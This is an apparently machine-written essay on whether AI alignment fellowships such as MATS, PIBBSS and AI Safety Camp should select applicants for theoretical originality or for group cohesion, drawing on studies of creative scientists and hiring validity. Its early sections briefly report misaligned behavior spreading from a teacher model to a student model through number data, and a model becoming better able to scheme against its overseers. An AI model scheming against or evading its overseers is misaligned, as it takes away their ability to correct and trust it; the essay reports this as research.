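# Recruiting for theoretical breakthroughs or for cohesion in AI alignment research programs

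## What is the choice between breakthroughs and cohesion?

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems, including those more capable than people, pursue what their designers or users intend. Many newcomers enter the field through fellowships, camps, residencies or incubators that select people and support their research for weeks or months. These programs have few places, so organizers have to decide what to look for in applicants. They may want people who could produce new theory, people who will work well with the rest of the group, or both. A program that wants both has to decide how much of one it would give up for the other.

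### Theory and experiment in alignment research

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) separates alignment from the wider field of AI safety. Safety covers every effort to prevent harm from AI, including standards and the way companies organize themselves, such as rules about who may release a chatbot. Alignment is the technical problem of keeping the objectives and behavior of very capable systems compatible with human values, even in the worst case. A training method that stops a chatbot from deceiving its users is an example of alignment work.

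Much alignment research is experimental. In one project, fellows in a program run by the AI company Anthropic had a "teacher" model that preferred owls generate sequences of numbers. They then trained a "student" model on those numbers, and the student came to prefer owls too. Misaligned behavior spread the same way. The effect survived rigorous filtering of the data, but it appeared only when the teacher and student had the same base model.

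Theoretical work deals with the concepts used in such an experiment, such as what it means for a model to "prefer" owls. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) point out in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* that researchers often describe current systems as having goals or preferences, though it remains unclear what having a preference-like state would mean. A theorist tries to supply the missing definition, or to prove what follows from one. A theoretical breakthrough is a new concept, formal result or research agenda that changes how others approach a problem. For example, Claude Shannon's 1948 definition of information let engineers calculate how much information a noisy telephone line could carry.

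### Why many call the field pre-paradigmatic

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn used "paradigm" for the concepts, problems and methods that researchers in a mature science share. A field that lacks this shared basis is pre-paradigmatic. Kuhn's examples included optics before Newton, when rival schools each started from their own account of what light is. *Pre-paradigmatic*, a short note from Dovetail, a group that studies the mathematical foundations of agents, applies the term to alignment but adds that researchers broadly agree on which phenomena and problems need a paradigm. Dovetail therefore frames many of its own problems as searches for definitions.

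The best evidence for the label is that researchers mean different things by "alignment". Jha and colleagues distinguish three ideals: a system that reliably does the task its user sets, one that does not worsen harmful trends in society, and one that does not pursue undesirable ends in the real world and so never tries to take control. These ideals can conflict. Reducing a model's tendency to state falsehoods helps against misinformation, but it may also make the model more aware of its situation and so better able to scheme against its overseers. Jha and colleagues make a conceptual argument and did not survey anyone, but they cite a 2025 citation analysis by Roytburg and Miller, which found that AI ethics researchers and AI safety researchers tend to cite their own side.

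Methods also look unsettled. Navaie coded ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. With only ten papers and one coder, the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28%. Poor incentives to check other people's work could also explain this result, so it is weaker evidence than the disagreement over concepts.

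The label fits some parts of the field better than others. In early 2024, staff of MATS, a large alignment fellowship, interviewed 31 researchers, funders and heads of organizations. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, by yams, Jones and colleagues, reports that funders of independent researchers wanted more proposals on a few promising existing directions and fewer speculative new agendas. Those funders evidently think some directions are settled enough to build on.

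The main argument for recruiting for breakthroughs is that a field without a paradigm may need someone to propose one, whereas a skilled newcomer to a field that has one can build on it. The lack of a paradigm also makes such people harder to find, because selectors have no shared standard for judging new ideas.

### What the programs are

The names for types of programs overlap considerably. A fellowship usually means a stipend and a mentor, and a camp puts people into teams to work on a project. A residency gives experienced researchers time and colleagues. *PIBBSS research residency 2026* announced one mainly for people at doctoral level and beyond. An incubator helps people start their own research agenda or organization. It is more useful to distinguish programs by who decides what a participant will work on.

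- The Anthropic Fellows Program lasts four months and covers experimental questions; mentors pitch projects and fellows choose among them, according to Anthropic.
- AI Safety Camp is a three-month online program in which teams work on projects fixed in advance, and each project's lead picks the team.
- MATS, short for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, is a funded 12-week fellowship in Berkeley and London with 631 alumni by MATS's count; fellows join a mentor's research stream, and MATS now runs separate Empirical and Theory tracks.
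- PIBBSS, a fellowship from the organization now called Principles of Intelligence, brings about 20 researchers from fields such as neuroscience and philosophy together for about three months, and PIBBSS does not require them to arrive with a project.
- Refine was a three-month incubator that the London company Conjecture hosted in 2022 for people who would invent alignment agendas of their own.

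Originality matters more when participants have more say over the research question. A Refine fellow needed a new idea about what alignment is to do excellent work, while someone who joins a mentor's project can do excellent work without one.

Participants also spend a lot of time together. MATS provides housing, meals and shared offices. A retrospective from AFFINE, a retreat on the fundamental difficulties of alignment, describes a day of volleyball, a whiteboard argument that takes up the time set aside for reading, and chess variants until bedtime. If the others dread one participant, they can't easily avoid that person in such a setting.

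### Cohesion and the ways to select for it

Cohesion is the strength of the ties that hold a group together. Task cohesion is the members' shared commitment to the work. Four relay runners, for example, may barely speak outside training but all want the record. Social cohesion is the members' attachment to one another, as among friends who play football every Thursday and don't care who wins. A research group can be strong in one and weak in the other.

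A cohesion screen is any selection step that favors applicants the selectors expect to get on with the group or share its outlook. Housemates use one when they invite prospective tenants to dinner and give the room to the one they liked best. A conduct floor rejects applicants only when there is evidence that they have behaved harmfully, and does not rank the rest on fit. A library that lends to anyone except people who have damaged its books has a conduct floor.

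yams and colleagues sort researchers into three types, which they offer as a rough guide. Connectors originate concepts and agendas, and use them to decide which experiments are worth running. Iterators run experiments quickly and learn from each result. Amplifiers know enough to be useful as researchers but do their best work managing and communicating. In a restaurant, the Connector would invent the cuisine, the Iterator would cook a sauce forty times until it was right, and the Amplifier would keep the kitchen running on a Saturday night. The types do not line up neatly with theory and experiment, since most Connectors can design and run experiments themselves.

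### The vocabulary of traits and prediction

Psychologists often describe personality with five broad traits, the Big Five, three of which matter here. Openness is interest in ideas and novelty, conscientiousness is orderliness and self-control, and agreeableness is warmth and cooperativeness. An older model, from the psychologist Hans Eysenck, includes a trait called psychoticism, which means coldness, impulsiveness and nonconformity. It is not a diagnosis of psychosis.

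Researchers compare two groups on a trait using the effect size d, which is the difference between the groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individuals vary). If one class averages 65 on an exam, another averages 60, and both have a standard deviation of 10, then d is 0.5. If the scores also follow a bell curve, the average pupil in the better class scores higher than about 69% of the other class, so the two groups overlap heavily.

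A correlation, written r, measures how closely two quantities move together, on a scale from −1 through 0 (no linear relation) to 1. Height and shoe size have a high positive correlation. Predictive validity is the correlation between a selection score and later performance, for example between a violinist's audition marks and the conductor's rating a year later. If that correlation is 0.3 and both sets of scores follow a bell curve, about 60% of the violinists in the top half at the audition will be in the top half a year later, compared with 50% of violinists picked by coin toss.

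Selectors normally see later results only for the people they admit, which weakens the correlation they observe between selection scores and results. This problem is called range restriction. Height helps a great deal in basketball, but it predicts scoring less well among professionals because nearly all of them are tall. If a test correlates at 0.5 with performance among all applicants, and the admitted group's test scores spread only half as widely, the standard formula gives a correlation of about 0.28 within that group.

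### Two applicants for one place

Suppose a 12-week program has filled 19 of its 20 places, and two applicants remain. Both are invented.

Vera works alone and has no publications. She has sixty pages of notes proposing a new definition of what it means for a machine to have a goal, and one of the two experts who read them thinks her idea may be promising. In her interview, she told a mentor that his agenda rested on a confusion. A former collaborator calls her brilliant and exhausting, but nobody has accused her of mistreating anyone.

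Colin has two solid papers, both extending other people's methods. He codes quickly, answers messages and helps colleagues when they get stuck. His references are warm. When his interviewers asked what the field has got wrong, he gave a sensible summary of views they already held.

A program that screens for cohesion would choose Colin. If it only required a minimum standard of conduct, both candidates would pass, and it would have to choose between them on other grounds. If the program exists to find new theory, the case for Vera is that other people will probably do Colin's work anyway, while nobody else is doing the work in her notes.

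Whether to choose Vera over Colin depends on how likely she is to make a breakthrough and how much friction she would cause. As a made-up example, suppose an ordinary fellow, such as Colin, produces one unit of output, and friction with Vera would reduce the output of each of the other 19 fellows by 5%. Choosing her would then lose 0.95 units to friction, plus Colin's one unit. If she has a 1-in-50 chance of a breakthrough and otherwise produces nothing, the breakthrough must be worth about 98 units to justify choosing her. At a 1-in-10 chance, it must be worth about 20. If she causes no friction, both figures fall by nearly half. The selectors have only her notes, an interview and a reference to judge her chance of success and the friction she would cause.

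### Two assumptions behind the dilemma

The example deliberately makes the choice hard by assuming that original researchers are also difficult to work with. Several interviewees at growing organizations told yams and colleagues that research vision and taste seemed anticorrelated with collaborative skills such as compromise. These are impressions from a handful of employers, and they could arise even if the traits were unrelated. If an organization hires only people who are visionary, easy to work with, or both, then every colleague without vision will be easy to work with, and the visionaries will look difficult by comparison.

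The example also assumes that selectors can detect originality or difficulty before the program starts. There is reason to doubt this for originality, since yams and colleagues call it "extremely difficult" to identify Connectors in advance. A few interviewees thought that general intelligence or a programming test would be enough, but the more common view was that several experts need to talk with a candidate at length, usually over a period of weeks that is a large fraction of the program's length. Difficulty may be no easier to detect. Vera was blunt for an hour with a stranger who had power over her future, which may be weak evidence of how she would treat an officemate in week nine.

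If originality is unrelated to being difficult to work with, a patient program can look for people who are both original and pleasant, and give up little. If selectors cannot recognize originality, accepting abrasive applicants in the hope of a breakthrough adds friction without making a breakthrough more likely. If selectors cannot predict who will be difficult, screening for cohesion mostly removes people who interview badly or hold unusual opinions, with no benefit to the group.

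Both assumptions can be tested. Researchers can measure personality and creative achievement in the same people to see whether the more original ones are harder to work with. They can also compare selectors' scores at admission with what each person went on to do. Most studies of either kind cover scientists, students and employees outside AI, many of whom had years to show what they could do, whereas a MATS fellow has twelve weeks.

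## Which traits set highly creative scientists apart?

In 1874 Francis Galton published what 180 English men of science had told him about themselves, and he was impressed by their energy, perseverance, good memories and need for independence. Since the 1950s most researchers studying scientists' personalities have used standard questionnaires. Many of their studies compare scientists with everybody else, which is of limited use to a research program because nearly all its applicants already do research or are about to start. Selectors need to know how more creative scientists differ from less creative ones.

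### Three comparisons that are easy to merge

In 1998 the psychologist Gregory Feist published a meta-analysis that pooled 83 studies. *In Search of the Creative Scientific Personality* (Grosul, 2010) explains that he assigned the studies' personality scales to the Big Five traits and calculated effect sizes. He compared scientists with nonscientists, more creative scientists with less creative ones, and artists with nonartists. The abstract of Feist's paper merges the three comparisons and describes creative people in general as open, self-confident, driven and dominant, but also hostile and impulsive. Someone who read only the abstract could reasonably expect a brilliant theorist to be hard to work with.

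Compared with nonscientists, the typical scientist in these studies was careful and fairly conventional. *Predicting interest in and attitudes toward science from personality* (Feist, 2012) reports figures from 26 studies of nearly 5,000 scientists and science students. Scientists averaged 0.51 standard deviations higher on conscientiousness and 0.28 higher on introversion, but only 0.11 higher on openness. Feist's 2006 review also gave a figure of 0.30 for scales measuring the closed end of openness, which he scored separately.

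Newer data contradict part of this. *An investigation of the personality traits of scientists versus nonscientists* compares 2,015 scientists with 78,753 people in other occupations. The scientists were less conscientious, more open and less assertive. The two results may differ because Feist's pool included students, or because the nonscientists held different kinds of jobs. Both results concern who becomes a scientist.

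Creative scientists scored about a third of a standard deviation higher on openness than less creative scientists, according to Feist. Matuschak, in *Exceptional ability may correlate with personality traits*, lists further results from Feist's 1998 paper, most of them from the California Psychological Inventory, a questionnaire about everyday attitudes and behavior. Creative scientists scored 0.77 standard deviations higher on tolerance, 0.69 on self-acceptance, 0.55 on flexibility, 0.53 on dominance, and 0.50 on a scale for doing well when nobody else sets the task. Matuschak's text is a set of reading notes, and it also gives an impossible correlation of 1.015 for a study of architects. But its figure for openness, 0.31, agrees with Feist's summary, so the other figures for scientists are probably right too.

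Scientists are more introverted than other people, yet creative scientists scored 0.39 higher on extraversion than their less creative colleagues. In *The Language of Creativity*, Ahmed and Feist (2021) suggest explaining this by splitting extraversion into sociability and dominance. Creative people tend to be low in sociability and high in dominance.

The abstract's unflattering portrait comes partly from artists, who account for most of the impulsiveness. According to Ahmed and Feist, creative people in art tend to be less conscientious, but the relationship is different in science. Grosul summarizes the 1998 results as showing that creative artists are emotionally unstable and impulsive, while creative scientists are arrogant, self-confident, ambitious and autonomous. Grosul adds that the more creative scientists were also less conscientious than their peers. They may still be more conscientious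 than the general public.

All these differences are between averages, and the groups overlap a great deal. Suppose a program admitted only people who scored at least one standard deviation above the less creative scientists' average on openness. With a d of 0.31 and normally distributed scores, it would admit about 16% of the less creative scientists and only about 25% of the creative ones.

### Are creative scientists disagreeable?

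The tolerance scale, on which creative scientists score high, measures whether people accept beliefs and values that differ from their own. Feist's 2006 review treats it, along with flexibility, as evidence of openness. Someone can score high on it and still be difficult to work with. For example, a scientist might happily try a colleague's suggestion but harshly criticize how the colleague carried it out.

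The evidence that creative scientists are disagreeable comes mostly from older studies. According to Grosul, Feist found in 1998 that more creative scientists scored lower on agreeableness. Ahmed and Feist write that low agreeableness consistently accompanies creativity, but note that agreeableness had one of the smallest effects in the 1998 results. In *Finding and Developing the 21st Century Scientific Pioneer*, Roberts, Feist and colleagues (2024) describe creative scientists as low in agreeableness and high in openness, dominance, ambition and intelligence. Feist wrote or co-wrote all three publications, and they draw on overlapping research, so they should not count as three separate confirmations.

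Roberts and colleagues want researchers to test these findings in people other than older white men. The NOMIS Foundation's *Identifying the 21st Century Pioneering Scientist*, about a research project on the same question, describes the 20th-century pioneer as a Western, confident, iconoclastic male. Laboratories of the time may have accepted rudeness from such men but driven out women who behaved the same way, in which case the studies' findings on disagreeableness partly reflect whose rudeness was tolerated.

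One older study did look at women. In 1971 Ravenna Helson compared creative female mathematicians with less creative ones who had similar IQs. Observers who did not know which group each woman belonged to rated the creative mathematicians as more rebellious and less conventional in their thinking. This is good evidence that they were nonconformist, but nonconformists can still be kind. Vera's bluntness in her interview could be this sort of nonconformity.

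Hans Eysenck expected creative people to be cold as well as unconventional. He argued that creative ideas come from combining things that most people keep apart. Someone who filters out fewer irrelevant associations has more to combine, and Eysenck thought that people high in psychoticism filter less. If he was right, scientists who score high on his psychoticism scale should produce more creative work.

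Grosul tested this. She emailed 3,183 faculty members at 16 American research universities and got 318 replies, of which 145 were usable. They came from seven fields, ranging from physics and biology to anthropology. The scientists answered 44 questions about the Big Five and six yes-or-no questions about psychoticism. For each of them Grosul then combined four measures of output:

- the number of papers;
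- the number of citations;
- the h-index, which is 10 for someone with ten papers that each have at least ten citations, but not eleven with at least eleven;
- an index that rewards papers for receiving many citations while citing few others, and divides the credit among coauthors.

Contrary to Eysenck, scientists higher in psychoticism had lower output (r = −0.17). More open scientists had higher output (r = 0.21), even though in this sample they also tended to be slightly higher in psychoticism (r = 0.22). Career length mattered far more than any personality trait. Once Grosul controlled for it, along with gender and department, all the personality traits together explained a further 8% of the variation in output.

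The correlation for agreeableness was −0.08, which is not statistically significant. This part of the analysis included 125 scientists, giving a 95% confidence interval of about −0.25 to 0.10, so the survey rules out a strong tendency for productive scientists to be disagreeable but not a mild one. The relationship nearly disappeared when Grosul controlled for the other traits and demographics. Grosul and Feist published a later version of this work in 2014 as *The Creative Person in Science*.

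The survey is weakened by its low response rate, since nine in ten of the scientists Grosul contacted did not reply. Hostile people may be less likely to answer a stranger's survey, and Grosul suggests that some highly creative scientists were too busy. She also raises the psychologist Dean Simonton's distinction between scientists who extend an existing framework and iconoclasts who break with it. The iconoclasts might be less agreeable, and a survey of ordinary faculty would include few of them. Grosul proposed this possible explanation after her predictions failed, and she has no data on it. It still matters for alignment, because a program that wants new research agendas hopes to recruit a few iconoclasts.

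Research on ordinary workplaces gives no reason to think that creativity requires disagreeableness. *An examination of the role of Big Five personality traits*, a 2025 study of employees at Sudanese public universities, reports that more agreeable employees were also more creative. This is only weak evidence about theorists, because being creative in a university job is much easier than developing a new scientific theory.

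On balance, creative scientists seem more independent, confident and willing to take charge than their colleagues, but it is much less clear that they are colder or more hostile. Disagreeableness might help someone get an idea adopted, but that is different from having the idea. A program therefore has little reason to treat abrasiveness as a sign of originality, and some reason to hope it can find people who are both original and decent to work with.

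### Openness, intellect and cognitive ability

Openness is the trait researchers agree on most. *Shared variance in creative self-beliefs*, a 2026 paper on adolescents and adults in general, still describes it as the most consistent part of the creative personality. But openness covers both an interest in art, fantasy and feelings and an interest in abstract ideas and reasoning, which psychologists call intellect. A person may have the first interest without the second.

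In *Openness to Experience and Intellect Differentially Predict Creative Achievement*, Kaufman, Quilty and colleagues (2016) separated openness from intellect in four samples totaling 1,035 people. The artistic side of openness predicted creative achievement in the arts, and intellect predicted it in the sciences. Scores on cognitive ability tests seemed to account for part of the link between intellect and scientific achievement. Few of the participants were professional scientists, so the result concerns scientific achievement across a broad population. It suggests that a program recruiting theorists would learn more from whether applicants enjoy hard abstract problems than from their travels or taste in music.

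Psychologists disagree about how much cognitive ability matters among people who are already very able. Grosul describes a widely held view that intelligence and creativity rise together up to an IQ of about 120 but are barely related above that. One example is Lewis Terman's study of about 1,500 children with very high IQs, which began in the 1920s. They did well in school and in their careers, but Feist judged them relatively uncreative. Terman had also tested two future winners of the Nobel Prize in Physics, William Shockley and Luis Alvarez, as children, but left them out because their scores were too low.

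The two missed laureates don't show that ability stops mattering above some threshold. Nobel Prizes are so rare that a group of 1,500 would probably win none even if its members were many times likelier than average to get one. Lubinski and Benbow (2021) reject the idea of a threshold and attribute it to design flaws in earlier studies. One common flaw is a test that is too easy. If every strong pupil gets nearly full marks, the marks can't predict which of them will do best.

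The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth avoided this by giving adolescents a test meant for college applicants. *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* (Park, Lubinski and Benbow, 2008) followed 1,586 of its participants, all in the top 1% of ability, for more than 25 years. All had taken the mathematics part of the SAT by age 13. Those with higher early scores were more likely to have a patent or scientific publication as adults. This held separately among people whose highest degree was a bachelor's, a master's or a doctorate, so time spent in education doesn't fully explain the difference.

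The test was taken decades before the achievements, which is a major advantage over most research on creative scientists. A high score may still have given people opportunities, such as special courses or places at better universities. A single patent or publication is also a modest achievement, and many people have one without changing how anyone thinks. The study is good evidence that differences in ability still matter among very able people, but weaker evidence about who will produce a theoretical breakthrough.

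Even extreme ability often leads somewhere other than research. The Vanderbilt Kennedy Center describes a related study of 259 people who had scored in the top 1 in 10,000 for their age as adolescents. About 37% earned doctorates, which is a remarkable share but still a minority. What people want to do with their ability also matters.

### Drive and persistence

Feist's 2006 review describes Busse and Mansfield's 1984 study of 196 biologists, 201 chemists and 171 physicists. The best predictor of how much these scientists published was their commitment to work, meaning a need to concentrate on it intensively for long periods. The finding held after the researchers accounted for age.

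The kind of drive also matters. In 1980, Helmreich and colleagues surveyed 196 academic psychologists and distinguished three motives: liking difficult tasks, liking hard work and liking to beat other people. Psychologists who liked difficult tasks or hard work tended to have more publications and more citations, while competitive ones tended to have more publications but fewer citations. Perhaps the competitive psychologists rushed work out or chose safe topics, though the correlations can't show why. Selectors who value ambition might therefore ask whether an applicant is more interested in solving the problem or in beating other people.

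These scientists described themselves when their careers were already underway. *Who Shines Most Among the Brightest?* (McCabe, Lubinski and Benbow, 2020) instead followed 714 students who were in their first or second year at top American graduate schools in 1992. It identified which of them had become leaders in science or technology 25 years later, such as full professors at research universities or chief executives. The future leaders had been more focused on their careers and more willing to work long hours. Differences in interests, values and personality were small to medium. The leaders included people who rose through management, so the study measures success more than originality.

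Other, less precise work has reached similar conclusions. The psychologist Paul Torrance and his successors followed pupils from two Minnesota elementary schools for more than 50 years. A love of work, persistence, a sense of mission and comfort with being in a minority of one predicted creative achievement, often better than measures of school performance did. Barrett coded biographies of eminent scientists for a dissertation and found that the way they organized their work showed some promise as a predictor of their creativity, but adversity did not predict it. *Motivation Mojo*, Agres's article on Feist's 2006 book, lists exceptional motivation, self-confidence, openness and tolerance as predictors of eminence.

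Drive matters partly because a scientist who finishes more projects gets more chances at a good one.

### When a scientist's best paper comes

Roberta Sinatra and colleagues measured the role of chance in *Quantifying the Evolution of Individual Scientific Impact* (2016). For each of 2,887 physicists, they put the papers in order of publication and identified the one with the most citations after ten years. It was equally likely to be the first paper, the last or any in between. Scientists often publish their best-known work fairly early, but Sinatra and colleagues attribute this to how many papers scientists write in those years.

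They then modeled the impact of a paper as the product of two numbers:

citations after ten years = Q × p

Here p is luck, which varies from paper to paper and follows the same distribution for everyone. Q is specific to each scientist and stays roughly constant through a career. If two physicists each have a project with p = 10, the one with a Q of 1 gets 10 citations and the one with a Q of 4 gets 40. A physicist with a low Q can still write a famous paper, but needs more luck or more attempts.

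Because a researcher's best paper comes at a random point among their papers, a short program could choose exactly the right people and see no breakthrough before they leave. If a researcher writes 40 papers in a career and two of them come out of a fellowship, there is a 5% chance that the best paper is one of those two.

The steadiness of Q is more encouraging, because it means there is something lasting about researchers that a program could try to select for. But Q can only be calculated from papers that already have citations. Vera has no papers, and Colin's two are too few to separate skill from luck. Sinatra and colleagues also did not break Q down into personality or ability, and some of it may come from a famous supervisor, a well-funded laboratory or a field where everybody cites generously.

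### Why these findings do not show cause

Most studies of creative scientists measure personality after success, so it is hard to know whether traits such as self-confidence lead to discovery or result from it. A confident student may take on harder problems and so discover more. But winning prizes also makes people confident, and a professor with a famous theorem can interrupt a seminar without being rebuked. This doubt applies especially to the large differences in self-acceptance and dominance.

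The best way to find out is to measure people early and follow them over time. In a study Feist and Frank Barron reported in 2003, observers rated a group of men at age 27, and researchers assessed their lifetime creativity at 72. Ratings of intellect and potential predicted lifetime creativity, and personality explained up to 20% more of the variation. The most creative men had been more tolerant and more interested in people's motives. Their later fame can't have produced those early scores, though a third factor, such as a good supervisor, could have affected both.

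Citations are a poor measure of originality. A handy review or a piece of software may be cited thousands of times without containing a new idea, and a paper that does contain one may go unread for years. Grosul quotes a count of 783,339 papers from 1981, 47% of which had never been cited, and some of those must have been original. *Relationships of personality to differential conceptions of creativity* reports that, across 96 studies, the share of creativity that personality explained differed by a factor of up to eight depending on how researchers assessed creativity. The share was higher when they counted products or asked people about themselves than when outsiders rated the work.

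This problem is worse for alignment theory, much of which first appears in online posts that citation databases don't cover. Grosul had a similar problem and dropped 19 computer scientists because the database she used covered their field too poorly, so her results leave out the academic discipline closest to alignment research. Citations also favor work that many others can build on right away, which is more common where researchers already share concepts and methods. Selecting researchers by citations in a pre-paradigmatic field may therefore favor Iterators and overlook Connectors.

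The age of the people studied also limits what alignment programs can learn. Grosul's scientists were 49 on average, and fellowship applicants are usually much younger. Applicants also know that a place depends on their answers, so few would describe themselves as "disorganized."

The table below summarizes the findings. The ratings in the last column reflect the strength of the evidence linking each trait to creative work in science, not the size of the difference.

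| Trait | What researchers found | Strength of evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Openness | d = 0.31 between more and less creative scientists; r = 0.21 with output in Grosul's survey | Fairly strong, but the difference is small |
| Cognitive ability | Within each degree level, higher scores by age 13 went with more patents and publications (Park and colleagues) | Strong for producing some research, weaker for breakthroughs |
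| Drive | Best predictor of number of papers in Busse and Mansfield's study; no pooled d | Moderate; several kinds of study agree |
| Tolerance of other views | d = 0.77; also predicted lifetime creativity in Feist and Barron's study | Moderate; mostly older samples |
| Self-acceptance and dominance | d = 0.69 and d = 0.53 | Moderate for a difference, weak for cause, since success may raise both |
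| Conscientiousness | d = 0.51 between scientists and nonscientists, with a later study finding the reverse; creative scientists lower than their peers in 1998; r = −0.03 with output in Grosul's survey | Weak and contradictory |
| Low agreeableness | Among the smallest effects in 1998; r = −0.08 in Grosul's survey, not significant | Weak |
| Psychoticism | r = −0.17 with output in Grosul's survey, the opposite of Eysenck's prediction | Weak; one survey with a 10% response |

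## How well can selectors pick original researchers in advance?

A trait can differ on average between two groups of scientists and still be a poor guide to any one applicant. For instance, the difference in openness between more and less creative scientists corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.15 if the two groups are the same size. Programs can also interview applicants, test them, or ask experts to judge their ideas.

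### What common hiring methods predict

In 1998 the psychologists Frank Schmidt and John Hunter summarized the research on how well hiring methods predict job performance, and more than 6,500 later works cite their summary. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, a 2022 paper, argued that many of the figures were too high. A year later Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, put the old and new estimates of predictive validity side by side:

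| Method | Schmidt and Hunter | Sackett and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Conscientiousness questionnaire | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Agreeableness questionnaire | no estimate | 0.10 |
| Openness questionnaire | no estimate | 0.06 |

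In a structured interview, every candidate answers the same questions about the job, and interviewers score the answers on a fixed scale. A work sample is a piece of the job, such as an afternoon of debugging for a programmer. Sackett and colleagues conclude that methods designed around a particular job tend to predict performance better than measures of general traits do.

Validity varies a lot around these averages. For structured interviews, it ranged from 0.18 to 0.66 across the middle 80% of settings, so a carelessly designed interview may be little better than an informal conversation. The validity of ability tests may also have fallen since the older studies, because a meta-analysis of 113 studies from this century put it at 0.23. But ability has long been a very strong predictor of how well people learn in training, so it is more relevant to a fellowship than to many jobs.

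All the figures in the table are for overall job performance, often measured by a single general rating. Employees who do their assigned work well and help their colleagues get high ratings, but the ratings don't measure whether someone can invent a research agenda. Openness, for example, correlates with scientific creativity but barely predicts job performance. A method can therefore work well for hiring employees but poorly for finding theorists, or vice versa.

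### How many of the best applicants would get in?

Suppose 1,000 people apply to a program with 50 places, and it admits those with the highest selection scores. Ten of the applicants will later do work that puts them in the top 1% for originality. Assume that scores and later originality both follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.3. Work samples predict performance in ordinary jobs about that well, but 0.3 may be optimistic for originality.

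The cutoff for the top 5% of scores is 1.64 standard deviations above the average. Applicants in the top 1% for originality average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean on originality, but with a correlation of 0.3 their expected score is only 0.3 × 2.67, or 0.80. A typical member of the group therefore needs 0.84 standard deviations of good luck to get in. Luck in this example has a spread of 0.95, so about 19% of them will have enough. Repeating the calculation for other correlations gives:

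| Correlation between score and later originality | Share of the true top 1% admitted | Number admitted out of ten |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (random choice) | 5% | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 8% | 0.8 |
| 0.2 | 13% | 1.3 |
| 0.3 | 19% | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 36% | 3.6 |

At 0.3, the program finds nearly four times as many of these people as it would by choosing at random, but it still turns away eight of the ten. Even at 0.5, which is higher than any single method in the first table achieves for ordinary jobs, it turns away six. Adding places would help about as much as improving the test. With 100 places instead of 50 and a score still at 0.3, the program would admit 31% of the top group.

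In the example, even if everyone in the top 1% went on to make a breakthrough, a fellow admitted on a score with a validity of 0.3 would have only about a 1-in-27 chance of being in that group. If Vera had that chance and caused the friction assumed earlier, her breakthrough would have to be worth about 52 times an ordinary fellow's output to justify choosing her over Colin.

The result depends only on people's ranks, so it would be the same if originality didn't follow a bell curve and the most original person were worth a thousand times as much as the next. The more important assumption is that the correlation holds at the very top. A score might separate weak researchers from competent ones but not competent ones from great ones, in which case the program would pick fewer of the top ten.

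### Why a program can't easily check its own scores

A program could try to measure the correlation by comparing fellows' admission scores with what they later achieve. Range restriction makes this much harder than it sounds. If r is the correlation among all applicants and u is the spread of scores among those admitted, as a fraction of the spread among all applicants, then:

correlation among those admitted = r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

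When a program admits only the top 5%, u is about 0.37, and a correlation of 0.3 among all applicants shrinks to about 0.12 among the fellows. The program would need results from nearly 600 fellows, or twelve cohorts of 50, to have an 80% chance of distinguishing 0.12 from zero. Meanwhile, its staff would see fellows with mediocre scores doing about as well as fellows with excellent ones, and might decide the scores were worthless.

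Researchers can also overcorrect with the formula, which is why the older hiring figures were too high. About 80% of the studies in this field test people who already have the job. Their employer chose them some other way, perhaps by interview, so their scores on the new test are nearly as spread out as applicants' scores. Sackett and colleagues calculated that the spread in such studies is usually more than 90% of the spread among applicants. If an employer uses the test itself to pick the top half, the spread falls to 60%. Earlier researchers had applied the large correction needed in the second case to both kinds of study. Oh, Le and Roth replied by describing conditions in which range restriction matters even for existing employees, but Sackett and colleagues think those conditions are too unusual to change the averages.

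A program can learn with little effort by giving current fellows a test that played no part in admitting them. Range restriction will affect the results much less than it affects the program's admission scores.

The effective altruism group at Yale University had this problem with a small fellowship that introduced students to effective altruism, which tries to work out which ways of helping others do the most good. Interviewers scored applicants from 1 to 5 on six scales. The organizers later ranked the fellows in each cohort by how involved they became, from dropping out to becoming president of the group. For four cohorts in 2019 and 2020, the correlations between this ranking and the ranking by interview score were −0.23, 0.10, 0.01 and −0.07. The organizers concluded that the scores had not predicted what they were meant to, and switched to admitting everyone above a baseline.

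Commenters objected that the analysis left out everyone with a low score. The organizers replied that they had admitted most of the people they interviewed in the two spring cohorts, so few low scorers were missing. That is a fair reply for those two, but all four cohorts were tiny. If each had about 15 fellows, the combined results are compatible with a correlation among fellows anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.2, so a correlation of 0.3 among everyone interviewed remains possible. The organizers also said that interviews take a lot of time and that they had no evidence of any benefit after two years. That was a reasonable ground for dropping the rankings, but it doesn't prove that the rankings had no value. Involvement in a student group is also very different from originality in research.

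### Do experts mark down new ideas?

A program looking for new theory will probably ask experts to judge applicants' ideas. Research funders do this on a large scale, and much of the evidence about expert judgment comes from their records.

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran an experiment inside a real grant competition at an American medical school. Scientists submitted 150 short proposals for research on endocrine disease. The experimenters randomly assigned 15 of them to each of 142 reviewers, who scored them from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written them. A librarian labeled each proposal with standard medical keywords, and the experimenters measured its novelty as the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the medical literature. A proposal could therefore count as novel if it combined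 two familiar topics for the first time.

In an experiment by Boudreau and colleagues, reviewers' scores rose with novelty at first, then fell for the most novel fifth of proposals. When the experimenters fitted a straight line and controlled for factors such as the author's publications and the proposal's length, the most novel proposals scored about 2.7 points lower than the least novel. Reviewers may have misunderstood ideas that did not fit what they already knew. Highly novel proposals may also be worse on average. The experimenters could not rule this out because they could randomize who read a proposal but not how novel it was.

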